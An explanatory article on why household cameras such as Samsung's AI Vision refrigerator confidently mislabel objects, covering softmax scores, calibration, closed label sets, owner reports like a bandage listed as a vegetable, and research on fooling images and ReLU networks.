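# Confident misrecognition in consumer vision systems: why household cameras mislabel objects and why the errors are hard to spot

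## How a camera turns a picture into a label and a confidence score

Consumer vision systems are household products that use a camera and recognition software to name what is in view. Refrigerators list the food on their shelves, security cameras report a person or a parcel at the door, robot vacuums steer around cables and socks, and phone apps identify plants and groceries. All of them make mistakes. A confident misrecognition occurs when the product gives a wrong name with no indication that it might be wrong, so a wrong entry in a list looks just like the correct ones.

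Two kinds of software can name the objects in an image. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list and gives its choice a confidence score. A vision-language model generates a phrase from the image. Some products appear to use both. The classifier is easier to follow step by step, and much of the research on machine confidence began with classifiers.

### From photograph to label

Appliance makers seldom publish how their recognition software works, but in *A smart fridge with AI-enabled food computing*, Nong, Tran and colleagues (2025) describe a complete refrigerator monitoring system that they built in Ho Chi Minh City. A small camera photographs the interior once a minute. YOLO, a widely used program for finding and naming objects in images, draws a box around each fruit or vegetable and labels it. A web page then shows the photograph with its boxes, next to a table of items and quantities.

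Suppose one of these cameras photographs a carrot. The software has to find the carrot before it can name it, and errors already occur at this step. Nong and colleagues report that overlapping items and half-hidden views often lead to miscounts and wrong labels. YOLO finds and names objects in one pass, while other systems crop the area around the object and send it to a separate classifier.

The network then converts the pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarise the picture. Roughly, these measure properties such as orangeness, taper or leafiness, though few individual features have such a clear meaning. ViT-B/16, a common image network, produces 768 of them. The last layer uses the features to compute a logit for each label, which is a raw score that has not yet been converted to a probability. It multiplies each feature by a weight for that label, adds up the products and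 adds a constant. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) writes this step as z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the list of features, W holds the weights, b holds the constants and z is the list of logits.

A formula called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. The system picks the label with the largest number and uses that number as the confidence score. Many systems accept the label only if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstain, meaning they don't name the object. When a system names the object, a word such as "carrot" appears on a screen, usually without the score.

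Reducing a picture to a score discards a lot of information. Shin and Kim calculate that, for any given picture, the score from ViT-B/16 responds to small changes in only one of the 768 directions in which the features can vary. Two pictures can therefore have very different features and still get the same score.

### What softmax compares

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Take a classifier with four labels, and a photograph for which it computes logits of 4 for carrot, 1 for tomato, 0.5 for pepper and 0 for apple. The score for carrot is

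e^4 / (e^4 + e^1 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 54.60 / 59.97 = 0.91

Now take a second photograph, for which every logit is lower by 10.

| Label | Logit, photo 1 | e^logit | Score | Logit, photo 2 | e^logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 4 | 54.60 | 0.91 | −6 | 0.002479 | 0.91 |
| Tomato | 1 | 2.72 | 0.05 | −9 | 0.000123 | 0.05 |
| Pepper | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.03 | −9.5 | 0.000075 | 0.03 |
| Apple | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −10 | 0.000045 | 0.02 |

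The scores are identical because subtracting 10 from every logit divides every term in the numerator and denominator by the same factor, about 22,000, which cancels. If a logit measures the evidence for a label, the second photograph offers far weaker evidence for all four labels. But carrot still beats tomato by three points, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. It compares the labels with one another without testing whether any of them fits.

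Something similar happens in real networks. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave two pictures to a network trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles. The picture from one of those categories got a confidence score of 1.0, and the picture of a house number got 0.99. The logits for the two pictures differed clearly, and some error-detection software uses that difference.

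However, low logits don't necessarily mean that the network has never seen such an object. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits, so training gives the network no reason to make their overall level meaningful. In the paper's experiments, the level still carried some information, but in the network where the effect was clearest, that information was mostly about contrast, sharpness and brightness, so a dim photograph of an ordinary carrot might also shift the logits.

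An unknown object also doesn't have to produce low logits. *COSTARR* (2025) describes a "familiarity hypothesis" that methods based on logits or softmax reject an unknown object only when it lacks familiar features. An orange, tapering dog toy has plenty of familiar features, so it could well receive the logits in the left half of the table.

Some detectors instead score each label separately, so the scores need not add up to 1 and can all be low at once. An outsider cannot tell which design an appliance uses without the maker's documentation.

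### Closed label sets and three sources of error

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, called its closed label set. For example, a network trained on horses and giraffes will classify a picture of an elephant as a horse or a giraffe, because it has no other label to choose from (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026, *COMBOOD*).

A household camera's list of possible labels can be short. As of April 2025, Samsung said its AI Vision Inside refrigerators could recognise 37 foods and that unrecognisable items might appear as blank. The blank entry lets the system avoid choosing a label from the closed set, but how well this works depends on the rule that triggers it, which Samsung does not give in its note. If the rule were a threshold of 0.8 on the softmax score, the second photograph in the table above would still be labelled a carrot.

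Objects outside the label set are one of several sources of error. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three and illustrates them with an imaginary classifier that separates apes from bears.

If that classifier is given a picture of a meerkat or a house number, none of its labels is right. The picture is an out-of-distribution input, meaning an image unlike those the model was trained on, in this case because it shows something outside the label list. A picture of a mango would be out-of-distribution for the four-label vegetable classifier. Such images turn up even in collections that researchers have tried to keep free of them. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1,000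 labels, and found that 4.3% of the pictures had no correct label on the list.

A different problem arises when the right label is on the classifier's list but the classifier doesn't choose it because the object looks unfamiliar. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of an ape of a breed that was missing from the training pictures. In a refrigerator, the object might be a carrot seen end-on, through a plastic bag, or in a redesigned package. This is distribution shift, a change between training and use in how known objects look.

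The remaining source of error is ordinary confusion, in which the model gives a familiar kind of object, photographed in a familiar way, the label of something similar. For example, it might label a small red pepper a tomato. Jaeger and colleagues mention a poorly fitted model and pictures that lack the distinguishing detail as possible causes. The softmax score is most useful for this kind of error because the task is to compare labels. Logits of 3 for tomato and 2.8 for pepper, with the other labels far behind, give scores of about 0.55 and 0.45. A product could reasonably ask the user when the lead is this narrow.

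The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different fixes. More photographs of carrots in bags may help the camera recognise bagged carrots, but they will not add a label for mango. The distinction is harder to apply in a kitchen than in a laboratory. Yoghurt in a new tub is a case of distribution shift if the label is "yoghurt", but it falls outside the label set if the labels are the names of particular brands. The owner of the refrigerator sees the same wrong word in both cases.

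### When a score of 0.9 means 90%

A confidence score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often its labels are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration so that 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each should include 80 correct ones.

Suppose a refrigerator labels 200 items. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 70 of those labels are right. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.6, and 60 are right. The lower scores are well calibrated, but the higher ones are overconfident by 0.2. Researchers often summarise such results as the expected calibration error. They group the labels by score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The refrigerator's error is half of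 0.2 plus half of 0, or 0.1.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer classifiers and found them underconfident on images like those they had been trained on, whereas Guo and colleagues had found the networks of their day typically overconfident. People still often repeat the older finding as a general truth about neural networks. One of the newer models, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, more often than its scores implied, and had an expected calibration error of 0.094. When images differed from the training data, confidence rose relative to accuracy in old and new models alike, though much less in the new ones. The standard correction is to rescale the logits by a single number chosen on held-out images. This cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016 on familiar images, but on severely corrupted images it left another new model, EVA, worse calibrated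 than it was without correction. A score that a maker has tuned on clean photographs may therefore no longer match the camera's accuracy in a dim, crowded refrigerator, though this study did not test that setting.

Training also affects confidence scores. Nong and colleagues trained their vegetable detector in three ways. One version gave scores that roughly matched its accuracy, but the other two were severely underconfident, including one they had chosen because it was supposed to improve calibration. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean different things in different products.

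Good calibration doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, because it is measured over groups of labels. A classifier that gave every item a score of 0.9 and got nine in ten right would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for finding the errors. Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones as separate tasks.

### Models that write a phrase

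A vision-language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of choosing from a list of foods. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It can write "half a red cabbage in cling film" or "I can't tell what this is" without anyone having listed those answers in advance. Unlike in the elephant example, a suitable answer always exists, but the model may not produce it.

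This freedom has side effects. Kisel and colleagues gave several such models all 1,000 ImageNet names and told them to pick one, but the models sometimes replied with a name that was not on the list. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) reports that models left to name things freely tend to be right but too general, based on tests that included makes of car and types of aircraft. "Vegetable" for a carrot would be one such answer, and whether it counts as an error depends on what the user wanted.

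A specialised classifier can still be more accurate than a general model when choosing from a fixed list of labels. Kisel and colleagues measured 90.0% accuracy on the corrected ImageNet labels for EVA-02, a classifier trained for the task, and 82.4% for GPT-4o, a general model. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind current models, so the gap may have closed.

Confidence is harder to define here. One can ask the model to state a number or use the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, degraded by blur, glare, darkness and other faults of phone cameras. The small model Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. Under strong glare, it got about 13 answers wrong. A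 randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, where 50% is chance, and a higher token probability 91% of the time. The token probabilities evidently held information that the stated number did not. In severe darkness, both measures failed. Accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the average stated confidence was still 0.87.

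This was a small experiment with two small models, and Ferdous acknowledges that the wording of the prompt may partly explain the near-constant number. Training can improve stated confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that special training reduced the expected calibration error of the larger Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 on a range of reasoning tests. Token probabilities can also mislead, because a model that splits its probability between "scallion" and "spring onion" will look unsure even though both names are correct. Outside researchers often cannot obtain token probabilities from proprietary models.

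Some refrigerators now combine the two kinds of software. In May 2026, Samsung (2026) announced an update that adds cloud recognition, built with Google's Gemini models, to software that already recognized "40 pre-studied items". Samsung does not explain in the announcement which kind of software identifies which items, and mentions no confidence score for either.

### Two senses of "confident"

When people call a wrong label confident, they may mean that the software gave it a high score, or that the product displayed it without a "possibly", a percentage or a request to check it.

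How certain a label looks on screen does not reliably indicate its score. If the four-label classifier computes logits of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with the highest for carrot, then "carrot" wins with a score of 0.29, barely above the 0.25 of a random guess. A product without a threshold will still print "carrot", exactly as it would for a score of 0.91. A more cautious product could print "carrot?" even at 0.91.

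With most household products, users can inspect only the display. In Engadget's *Samsung's Bespoke update is big step towards a useful AI*, a reviewer whose refrigerator had labelled a bandage as a vegetable called the software "a bit overconfident". That fairly describes what the screen showed, but it is not evidence of a high confidence score, which the reviewer could not see and the software may not have computed. Samsung states that the refrigerator may list unrecognisable food as an unknown item, so the software presumably applies some test before it names an item. The screen does not show how strict that test is or whether it uses a confidence score.

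## A refrigerator that labelled a bandage as a vegetable

The refrigerator that listed a bandage as a vegetable runs AI Vision, Samsung's software for tracking the food inside. Samsung introduced its first refrigerator with a camera in 2016, according to Captain (2026) in *Samsung Bespoke Fridge is a Pricey Way to Use Gemini AI*, and it let owners look at the contents while away from home. AI Vision also identifies the food. Until May 2026 it used only software in the refrigerator, and since then it has also sent pictures to Google's Gemini models over the internet. People have reported strange entries from both versions.

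### How a food gets onto the list

The camera sits at the top of the main compartment and takes a picture when someone puts food in or takes it out. In the user manual for its RF23DB series, Samsung asks owners to wait for a beep after opening the door, then pause or move slowly in front of the camera. It also asks them to put foods in separately, because the software registers several foods put in together as one. When owners take a food out, they should keep the same side facing the camera as when they put it in, with no more than 65% of it covered. Presumably, this lets the software match the food to an entry on the list.

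Few people put away their shopping like this. Even when they take some care, they hold most of the food in their hand as it passes the camera, which points down. Engadget's *Samsung Bespoke Fridge with AI review*, written before Gemini arrived, mentions unclear pictures and a hand covering part of the food.

Samsung has said a little about how the older software named what was in a picture. The small print of Samsung's *Discover Family Hub™ the smart fridge range* describes a system inside the appliance that "combines food detection and classification models", so it can fail either at finding the food or at naming it. According to the same small print, the software also blurs the food's surroundings, which again requires it to locate the food. *Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator with AI Vision Inside*, a January 2024 report in the trade magazine KBB, adds that Samsung trained the system on about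 a million food photographs and that the camera also detects hand movements to track what goes in and out.

These models covered fresh food, mainly fruit and vegetables. For packaged food, the owner had to supply the names. Samsung (2025) explained that the software could recognise up to 50 packaged items that the owner had saved, provided the packaging kept its shape. Anything else went onto the list as a picture without a name.

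The May 2026 update removed much of this manual work. A Samsung representative quoted in Tom's Guide's *'2026 could be a tipping point' for the smart kitchen* said that the old system had to match food against a database on the device, whereas the new one uses data in the cloud and can also read labels. Optical character recognition, the technique for reading text in pictures, lets the software name a branded product that nobody has saved beforehand. Hwang (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 김호윤 셰프와 '비스포크 AI 쿠킹쇼' 개최*, a Korean news story about a Samsung cooking event, that it also works on handwriting, so a home-made label on a plastic box can supply a name too. Hwang also reports that Samsung began extending the new version to 2024 and 2025 models in September 2026.

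Samsung doesn't say whether the software in the appliance labels what it can and sends only the difficult pictures to Gemini, or whether Gemini determines the final label for every picture. The difference matters when a label is wrong, because the two parts would probably make different mistakes.

### How many foods it can recognise

The published counts differ. Samsung (2024) reported 33 foods in March 2024, and later figures range from 37 to more than 2,000.

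| Source | Version | Fresh foods | Packaged foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2024 | March 2024 | 33 | No figure |
| Samsung, 2025 | April 2025 | 37 | Up to 50, saved by the user |
| Engadget, earlier review | Before Gemini | 37 | 50 kinds |
| Engadget, May 2026 | Before Gemini | About 60 | About 50 |
| Engadget, May 2026 | With Gemini | More than 2,000 of both together | |
| Samsung, May 2026 | With Gemini | 40 "pre-studied items", plus an unstated number of fresh and packaged foods | |

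Engadget's two figures for fresh food before the update, 37 and about 60, are hard to reconcile. An update between the two articles might explain the difference, but Engadget doesn't mention one, and Samsung's 40 "pre-studied" items are much closer to the lower figure. The US version of Samsung's announcement (Samsung, 2026) leaves out the figure of 40.

Engadget describes the 50 packaged foods as kinds of food that the refrigerator could recognise, such as yoghurt or popcorn, but Samsung describes them as 50 empty places for the user to fill. A new refrigerator would therefore have recognised about 37 foods, not the hundred or so that Engadget gives as the starting point.

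Samsung's announcement doesn't contain the figure of 2,000. The Engadget reviewer tried the software at Samsung's headquarters before using it at home and may have heard the number there. Quartz (2026) repeats it but credits Engadget, so it isn't independent support. The figure's meaning is also unclear. A vision-language model has no fixed list of answers, so 2,000 could be the number of foods that someone tested, or the length of a list to which the software matches Gemini's answers. Either way, it measures how many foods the system can name, not how often it names them correctly.

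### The bandage

Engadget's reviewer had been using the refrigerator for eight months before trying an early version of the new software at home for two weeks. At some point, the reviewer's wife put some food back while wearing a brightly coloured bandage on her finger. The camera photographed the bandage and the software labelled it "as a veggie", in the reviewer's words. Engadget doesn't give the exact label or say whether the food in her hand got its own entry.

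Before the software misnamed the bandage, it had to select it as an item to name. This earlier mistake may be more important than the wrong name, since no food name would have been right. If the software blurs everything except food, and the reviewer could still recognise the bandage in the picture, then the software had probably marked the bandage as food. This is an inference from Samsung's description of the feature, and the blurring may simply have failed.

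If the older classifier supplied the name, the bandage was clearly an out-of-distribution input, because that classifier only had labels for foods. The next section covers experiments on why networks often give such pictures high scores.

If Gemini supplied the name, the explanation has to be different, because a large general model was almost certainly trained on many pictures of bandages and can write the word "bandage". A likelier cause would be the way the refrigerator used the model. The software might have cropped the picture so tightly that it cut out the finger and left only a small patch of bright colour. It might have prompted Gemini to name the food in the picture, which assumes there is some. Or it might have restricted Gemini's reply to a list of foods, which would bring back the problem of the closed label set. Samsung has not published the instructions sent with the pictures,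 so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

An earlier incident suggests that the refrigerator could make this kind of mistake without Gemini. The Daily Dot's *Let's see what the AI system thinks I have in my fridge* describes a TikTok video in which an owner, April Lauren, shows a picture of her husband's head that the refrigerator had registered as an avocado. The video's ID number dates it to about the end of May 2025, almost a year before the update. This is one owner's anecdote, but it closely resembles the bandage case because the camera photographed part of a person and the software listed it as a food.

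Samsung warns owners in the manual not to get close to the camera because it will photograph their bodies. The warning appears to concern privacy, since Samsung then suggests turning the camera off or covering it with a sticker. The manual doesn't mention that the refrigerator might list a body part as food.

### Why the unknown-item entry did not help

Samsung states in its small print for the Gemini version that a food item that is not recognisable "may be listed as an unknown item". As worded, this applies only when the software has classified an object as food but then fails to recognise it.

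The bandage was not food, so the software should have left it off the list. An "unknown item" entry would also have been a mistake, though a much less misleading one. Even that entry would have appeared only if the software had trouble recognising the picture, and a bright, sharply visible object may not cause that trouble. The only example Samsung gave in 2024 was food covered by a hand. A rule that responds to covered or blurry food could work as intended and still let through a clear picture of something that isn't food.

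If Samsung's rule is a threshold on the confidence score, the bandage may have passed because the threshold was low or because the score was high. If Gemini generated the name, there may have been no score, and the unknown-item entry might depend on Gemini labelling the item as unidentified. The word "may" in Samsung's sentence allows for all of these possibilities, and for unrecognisable items being given a name anyway.

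Samsung also has a commercial reason not to make the rule too strict. Owners have to type in each unknown item themselves, and the reviewer had complained about this in the previous version. A stricter rule would prevent some wrong names but leave more blanks. Without knowing how many correct names would become blanks, we cannot tell whether Samsung set the rule badly or the bandage was a rare error under a reasonable setting.

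### Reading the lid

The software made a different kind of error when reading text. During the same trial, it listed a tub of imitation cream cheese as "Philadelphia Plant-based". The reviewer was impressed at first, then noticed that the software had merely copied the words on the lid and that the name was incomplete. The entry was accurate but omitted what the product was.

This error doesn't fit neatly into any of the sources described in the previous section. The software did not choose a wrong label over a right one, and the tub was something it could recognise. The closest match is distribution shift, because a camera above the shelf sees the lid and may miss words on the side that a shopper would read in the store. But Engadget doesn't say where on the tub the missing words were. They might have been on the lid in smaller type, or the software might have read them but left them out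 of the entry.

The tub also shows why a high confidence score for text can mislead. A text reader can read the letters P-h-i-l-a-d-e-l-p-h-i-a correctly and give them a near-certain score, but that score doesn't measure whether the words name a food. A check on the reading score would probably have let this entry through.

By contrast, the new software correctly named a can of Bull Head Shallot Sauce, which the reviewer calls a niche ingredient from Taiwan used almost exclusively in Asian dishes. The old classifier could have named it only if the owner had saved it first. The new software may have read the name from the can, or Gemini may have recognised the design from pictures seen in training. The list shows only the finished name, so it doesn't reveal which happened. The reviewer also found that the refrigerator could tell Diet Coke from Coke Zero and count several of each. It could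 have told them apart by wording or colour, since the cans differ in both.

The sauce is good evidence that the update can identify some products far outside a list of 37 fruits and vegetables, but weak evidence about niche products in general. This is because a reviewer is more likely to write about an obscure sauce with the right name or a bandage with the wrong one than about the ordinary items on the food list. A later section covers experiments that test unusual products and partly visible labels more systematically.

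The review also says that at other times the software "seemingly just guesses", but it gives no examples, so these errors can't be sorted by cause. "Guesses" describes how the entries looked to a person reading them, and doesn't show that their confidence scores were low.

### Owners' reports

Other owners have shared anecdotes in online forums about mistakes, mostly by older Samsung cameras. People who post about food recognition tend to be annoyed by it, nobody has checked their claims, and the posts don't show how many items the same refrigerators named correctly.

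In *AI item identification what's inside*, posted on Samsung's forum in October 2023, mfreshley (2023) complained that the refrigerator had identified milk as lemonade, Pillsbury crescent rolls as soda and a container of Chinese food as pickles. It identified only eggs correctly. Turning the labels towards the cameras and waiting several weeks for the software to improve had not helped. A post in *Suggestion for SmartThing with Family Hub refrigerator that has AI Food recognition*, a discussion on another forum, describes a bottle of a popular beer that was listed as "baby food" although its label was in view. Lauren's refrigerator, the one with the avocado, also listed a bottle of ketchup as meat.

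Several of these errors make sense if the software relied on shape and colour. Crescent rolls come in a cylindrical tube that resembles a can, and milk and lemonade can both be pale liquids in similar bottles. These errors would then be ordinary confusion, or distribution shift if the software knew the product but not that packaging. Without the label list, one also can't rule out that the software had no label for crescent rolls. The Chinese food is even harder to identify, because a closed container hides its contents from any camera. Software can only recognise the container or read what someone has written on it.

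Text reading should help with the beer bottle and the ketchup, since both usually carry their names in large letters, but not with the head or the bandage. The older complaints are therefore a poor guide to how often the current version errs, even if they were typical when they were made.

### What happens to a wrong entry

A wrong name on the list matters more because Samsung connects the list to other features. In its May 2026 announcement, Samsung describes a widget called FoodNote that shows the ingredients a household used most in the past week and recommends recipes, and another called What's for Today? that can pick a dish based on the contents of the refrigerator. The software also alerts owners when food they often eat is running low. Samsung's support page *Keep track of what's in your smart fridge with Family Hub* adds that owners can send items from the list to a shopping list,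 or ask the voice assistant whether they have a particular food.

Suppose the refrigerator lists milk as lemonade. An owner who checks the list in a supermarket won't find milk and may buy a second carton. The recipe feature may leave out dishes that need milk, and a count of frequently used ingredients will record the milk as lemonade. One wrong label can cause all of these errors because the later features don't need to reanalyze the picture. Samsung doesn't say whether any of them reanalyze it.

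The effect on expiry reminders is less certain. According to Samsung's *Bespoke AI Refrigerator*, a product page last updated in June 2026, users should enter each expiry date by hand. A date copied from the carton will be right even if the refrigerator mislabels the food. But Engadget's reviewer found that for certain foods, such as avocados, the refrigerator tracked how long they had been inside and warned when they might be going off. The software presumably uses a typical storage time for each food. A wrong name could therefore lead to the wrong storage time and a late reminder, which is a worse outcome for fresh food than an unneeded carton of milk.

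The software removes an item from its list when it detects the item being taken out, but the bandage was never on a shelf and left on the woman's finger. The vegetable would therefore stay on the list unless the camera happened to photograph the bandage again and the software matched it to the entry. Engadget's earlier review notes that the software clears entries after a certain time, though the reviewer still had to delete some by hand.

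People can catch these errors because each entry comes with a photograph. The reviewer found that even a small icon was usually enough to identify an item, and an icon showing a bandage or a head makes the mistake obvious. But someone who asks the voice assistant or reads a recipe suggestion may never see the icon. The label "vegetable" also raises little suspicion because people expect vegetables on a list of food, whereas "unknown item" would probably prompt the owner to look. The errors that reach reviews and TikTok are probably the absurd ones, while sour cream labelled as yoghurt could stay on the list for weeks.

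An owner who notices a wrong label can easily correct it. Samsung lets users rename an item on the refrigerator's screen or in its phone app, SmartThings. Another user explained that on the older model in the forum complaint, the owner presses and holds the item in the picture and types the right name. That user thought the software might learn from such corrections over time but didn't claim to have seen it happen. Samsung says it may update its recognition models periodically but doesn't say whether it uses owners' corrections to do so.

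As its remaining safeguard, Samsung notes in the footnotes that users may need to "manually check and adjust the list to ensure its accuracy". This is an honest description of the product's limits but a weak way to catch errors, because an owner who checks every entry against the shelf is doing the work that the camera was supposed to save. Samsung's note also doesn't identify which entries are doubtful, so the owner has to check the whole list apart from the items that the software has already marked as unknown.

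### Whether wider coverage is worth the errors

Despite these limitations, the reviewer thinks the update is worthwhile and considers the increase from about 100 recognisable items to over 2,000 a very welcome improvement. This is because the reviewer uses the list by glancing at it while shopping, and the "Philadelphia Plant-based" entry gave enough information for that. An expiry warning was also useful as a prompt to go and look, even when it was wrong.

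To illustrate the trade with made-up numbers, suppose a household puts away 100 items. The old software names 40 and gets 2 wrong, leaving 60 without a name. The new software names all 100 and gets 5 wrong. The error rate per name is still 5%, but the household now has 95 correct names instead of 38, and 5 wrong ones instead of 2. This is a large gain for someone who never filled in the blanks. Someone who named all 60 by hand had 98 correct entries with the old software, so the new list is slightly less accurate but takes far less effort.

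The reviewer found typing on a refrigerator tedious, but the forum user who explained how to correct an entry ignores automatic recognition, adds everything by hand with its expiry date, and reports that food never goes to waste. The reviewer's verdict seems right for people who want a rough idea of what they have at home. It is less convincing for people who want to rely on the list without looking at the pictures, for instance to choose recipes for someone with an allergy. They might reasonably prefer a blank entry to a doubtful name, and Samsung doesn't describe any setting for that.

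Neither Samsung's announcements nor Engadget's reviews give an error rate. Samsung claims "greater accuracy" for the update but gives no figure and describes no test. Its advertising for the earlier version drew some outside scrutiny in the United States. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025) reports that Samsung agreed to drop some of its wording about AI Vision Inside and modify the claims. Because Samsung made these changes voluntarily, the advertising body did not examine whether the original claims were true.

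Demonstrations do not measure how often a system makes errors. At the CES trade show in January 2026, the journalists Kolbow-Lehradt and Müssig saw the Gemini version at work before its release. Their article, *Google Gemini recognizes what leftover food is still in the Samsung refrigerator*, reports that the system worked, but with few objects, wide gaps between them and staff who placed each item conspicuously slowly. These conditions are close to those that Samsung asks owners to create in its manual. The journalists concluded that they could hardly judge how the system would cope with a full refrigerator, half-empty containers and torn labels. Engadget's trial is more informative because it took place in a family's kitchen, but it covers one household for two weeks with early software, and the reviewer did not count the errors.

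A useful test would not be difficult to design. Someone could put away several hundred ordinary items as people normally do, write down what each one was, and compare that list with the refrigerator's. The test should count wrong names separately from unknown items, since they affect the owner differently, and put incomplete names such as "Philadelphia Plant-based" in a third category. It should also count entries that correspond to no food, because checking only the names of food on the shelves would miss errors like the bandage.

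## Experiments on confident answers to images of unknown things

If the refrigerator's older classifier named the bandage, it had to choose a food, but it did not have to give that food a high score. When nothing fits, a classifier with 37 labels could give each one a score of about 0.03, and a simple threshold would then keep the object off the list. In experiments since 2014, researchers have found that classifiers often give high scores instead, even to pictures of random noise.

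One reason is how people train classifiers. They usually feed the network labelled photographs and adjust its weights to raise the score of each correct label. Every training photograph has a correct label, so this procedure never rewards the network for giving all labels similar scores. Orange colour and a tapering shape are enough to separate carrots from tomatoes, peppers and apples, and once a network has learned to use them, training does little to make it check whether the object is a vegetable at all. Its response to a bandage is a side effect of weights adjusted to tell vegetables apart.

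### Images evolved to get high scores

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed how extreme these side effects can be. The experiments used two networks: LeNet, which reads handwritten digits and misread 0.94% of its test images, and AlexNet, which had learned the 1,000 ImageNet labels from 1.3 million photographs.

For each label, the researchers' program stored the image that had scored highest so far. At each step it picked a stored image at random, altered it slightly and ran the result through the network. If the altered image scored higher for any label than the image stored for that label, the program replaced the stored image with it. No person judged the images, and the program used only the network's scores.

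The researchers ran this search in two ways. The first changed pixels individually, starting from random noise. The second changed a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeated patterns.

| Network | Kind of image | Rounds of evolution | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Noise | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
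| AlexNet | Noise | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The noise images mostly failed to get high scores from AlexNet, although the program still found images that scored at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 labels. The patterns scored much higher, with a median of 88.11%, similar to AlexNet's scores for real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the search would produce recognisable pictures, but people would not have recognised the objects in the patterns.

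The patterns still had some features of the objects they were labeled as. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the score a little. The networks apparently relied on details that distinguish one label from the others, and much less on how the parts fit together.

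The search had more trouble producing images that the network confidently labeled as dogs or cats. The researchers suggested two possible explanations. One is that the training set contained more photographs of dogs and cats. The other is that ImageNet has many labels for similar breeds, so a pattern that raises the score for one spaniel probably raises it for another, and softmax divides the probability between them. If the similar labels do make the network harder to fool, a refrigerator camera that chooses from a short list of very different foods may be easier to fool.

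Some images also fooled networks that the program had never used. When the researchers retrained AlexNet from a different random start, the two versions gave the same label to 64% of the patterns, and both gave at least 99% confidence to 6%. Agreement fell to about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a network with a different design, so the networks shared only some of their weaknesses.

One possible remedy is to add the fooling images to the training set under their own label. For AlexNet, this reduced the median score of newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But LeNet was no harder to fool after 15 rounds of retraining, by which time fooling images made up a quarter of its training set. The researchers suspected that these patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

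They explained the high scores by pointing out that a classifier divides up the space of all possible images, but its training photographs occupy only a small part of that space. The region assigned to "carrot" can include vast numbers of images that look nothing like a carrot. An image in that region can get a high score if it is far from the border with any other label.

These experiments show that such images exist. They don't show how often a refrigerator camera would encounter one in ordinary use, where no program makes many thousands of attempts and reads the score after each, as it did here.

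### Why scaling up an image can push its score towards 1

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that explains one way high scores arise without a search for images that produce them. The theorem concerns networks built with ReLU, an operation that changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers alone. These networks apply ReLU after most of their layers.

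For a given image, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its number through, or off, giving zero. Apart from these units, the network only multiplies and adds. (Some networks also take the largest of several numbers, which does not affect the argument.) As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Images with the same pattern form a region within which the network is linear, and each region has its own weights and constants.

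Multiplying every pixel value by a growing number α moves the image outwards along a straight line in the space of images. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Because the number of regions is finite, the image must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In this final region, the gap between the logits for carrot and tomato is α times a fixed number, plus a constant, so when α is large the gap grows nearly in proportion to it. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the leading label's score approaches 1.

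For example, suppose the image given to the four-label classifier from earlier is already in its final region and, for simplicity, the constants are zero. Doubling the pixel values then doubles the logits.

| Pixel values multiplied by | Carrot | Tomato | Pepper | Apple | Score for carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9998 |

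The score for carrot rises because its lead over tomato has grown from 3 to 6 and then to 9. The image contains no new evidence that the object is a carrot. The score also rises if all the logits are negative. Doubling −6, −9, −9.5 and −10 gives −12, −18, −19 and −20, so every logit falls, but the score for carrot again rises from 0.91 to 0.996.

The theorem holds for almost every starting image, except those for which two labels remain exactly tied for first place. It also requires that no two labels have identical weights in any region, because the gap between two such labels would never grow. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

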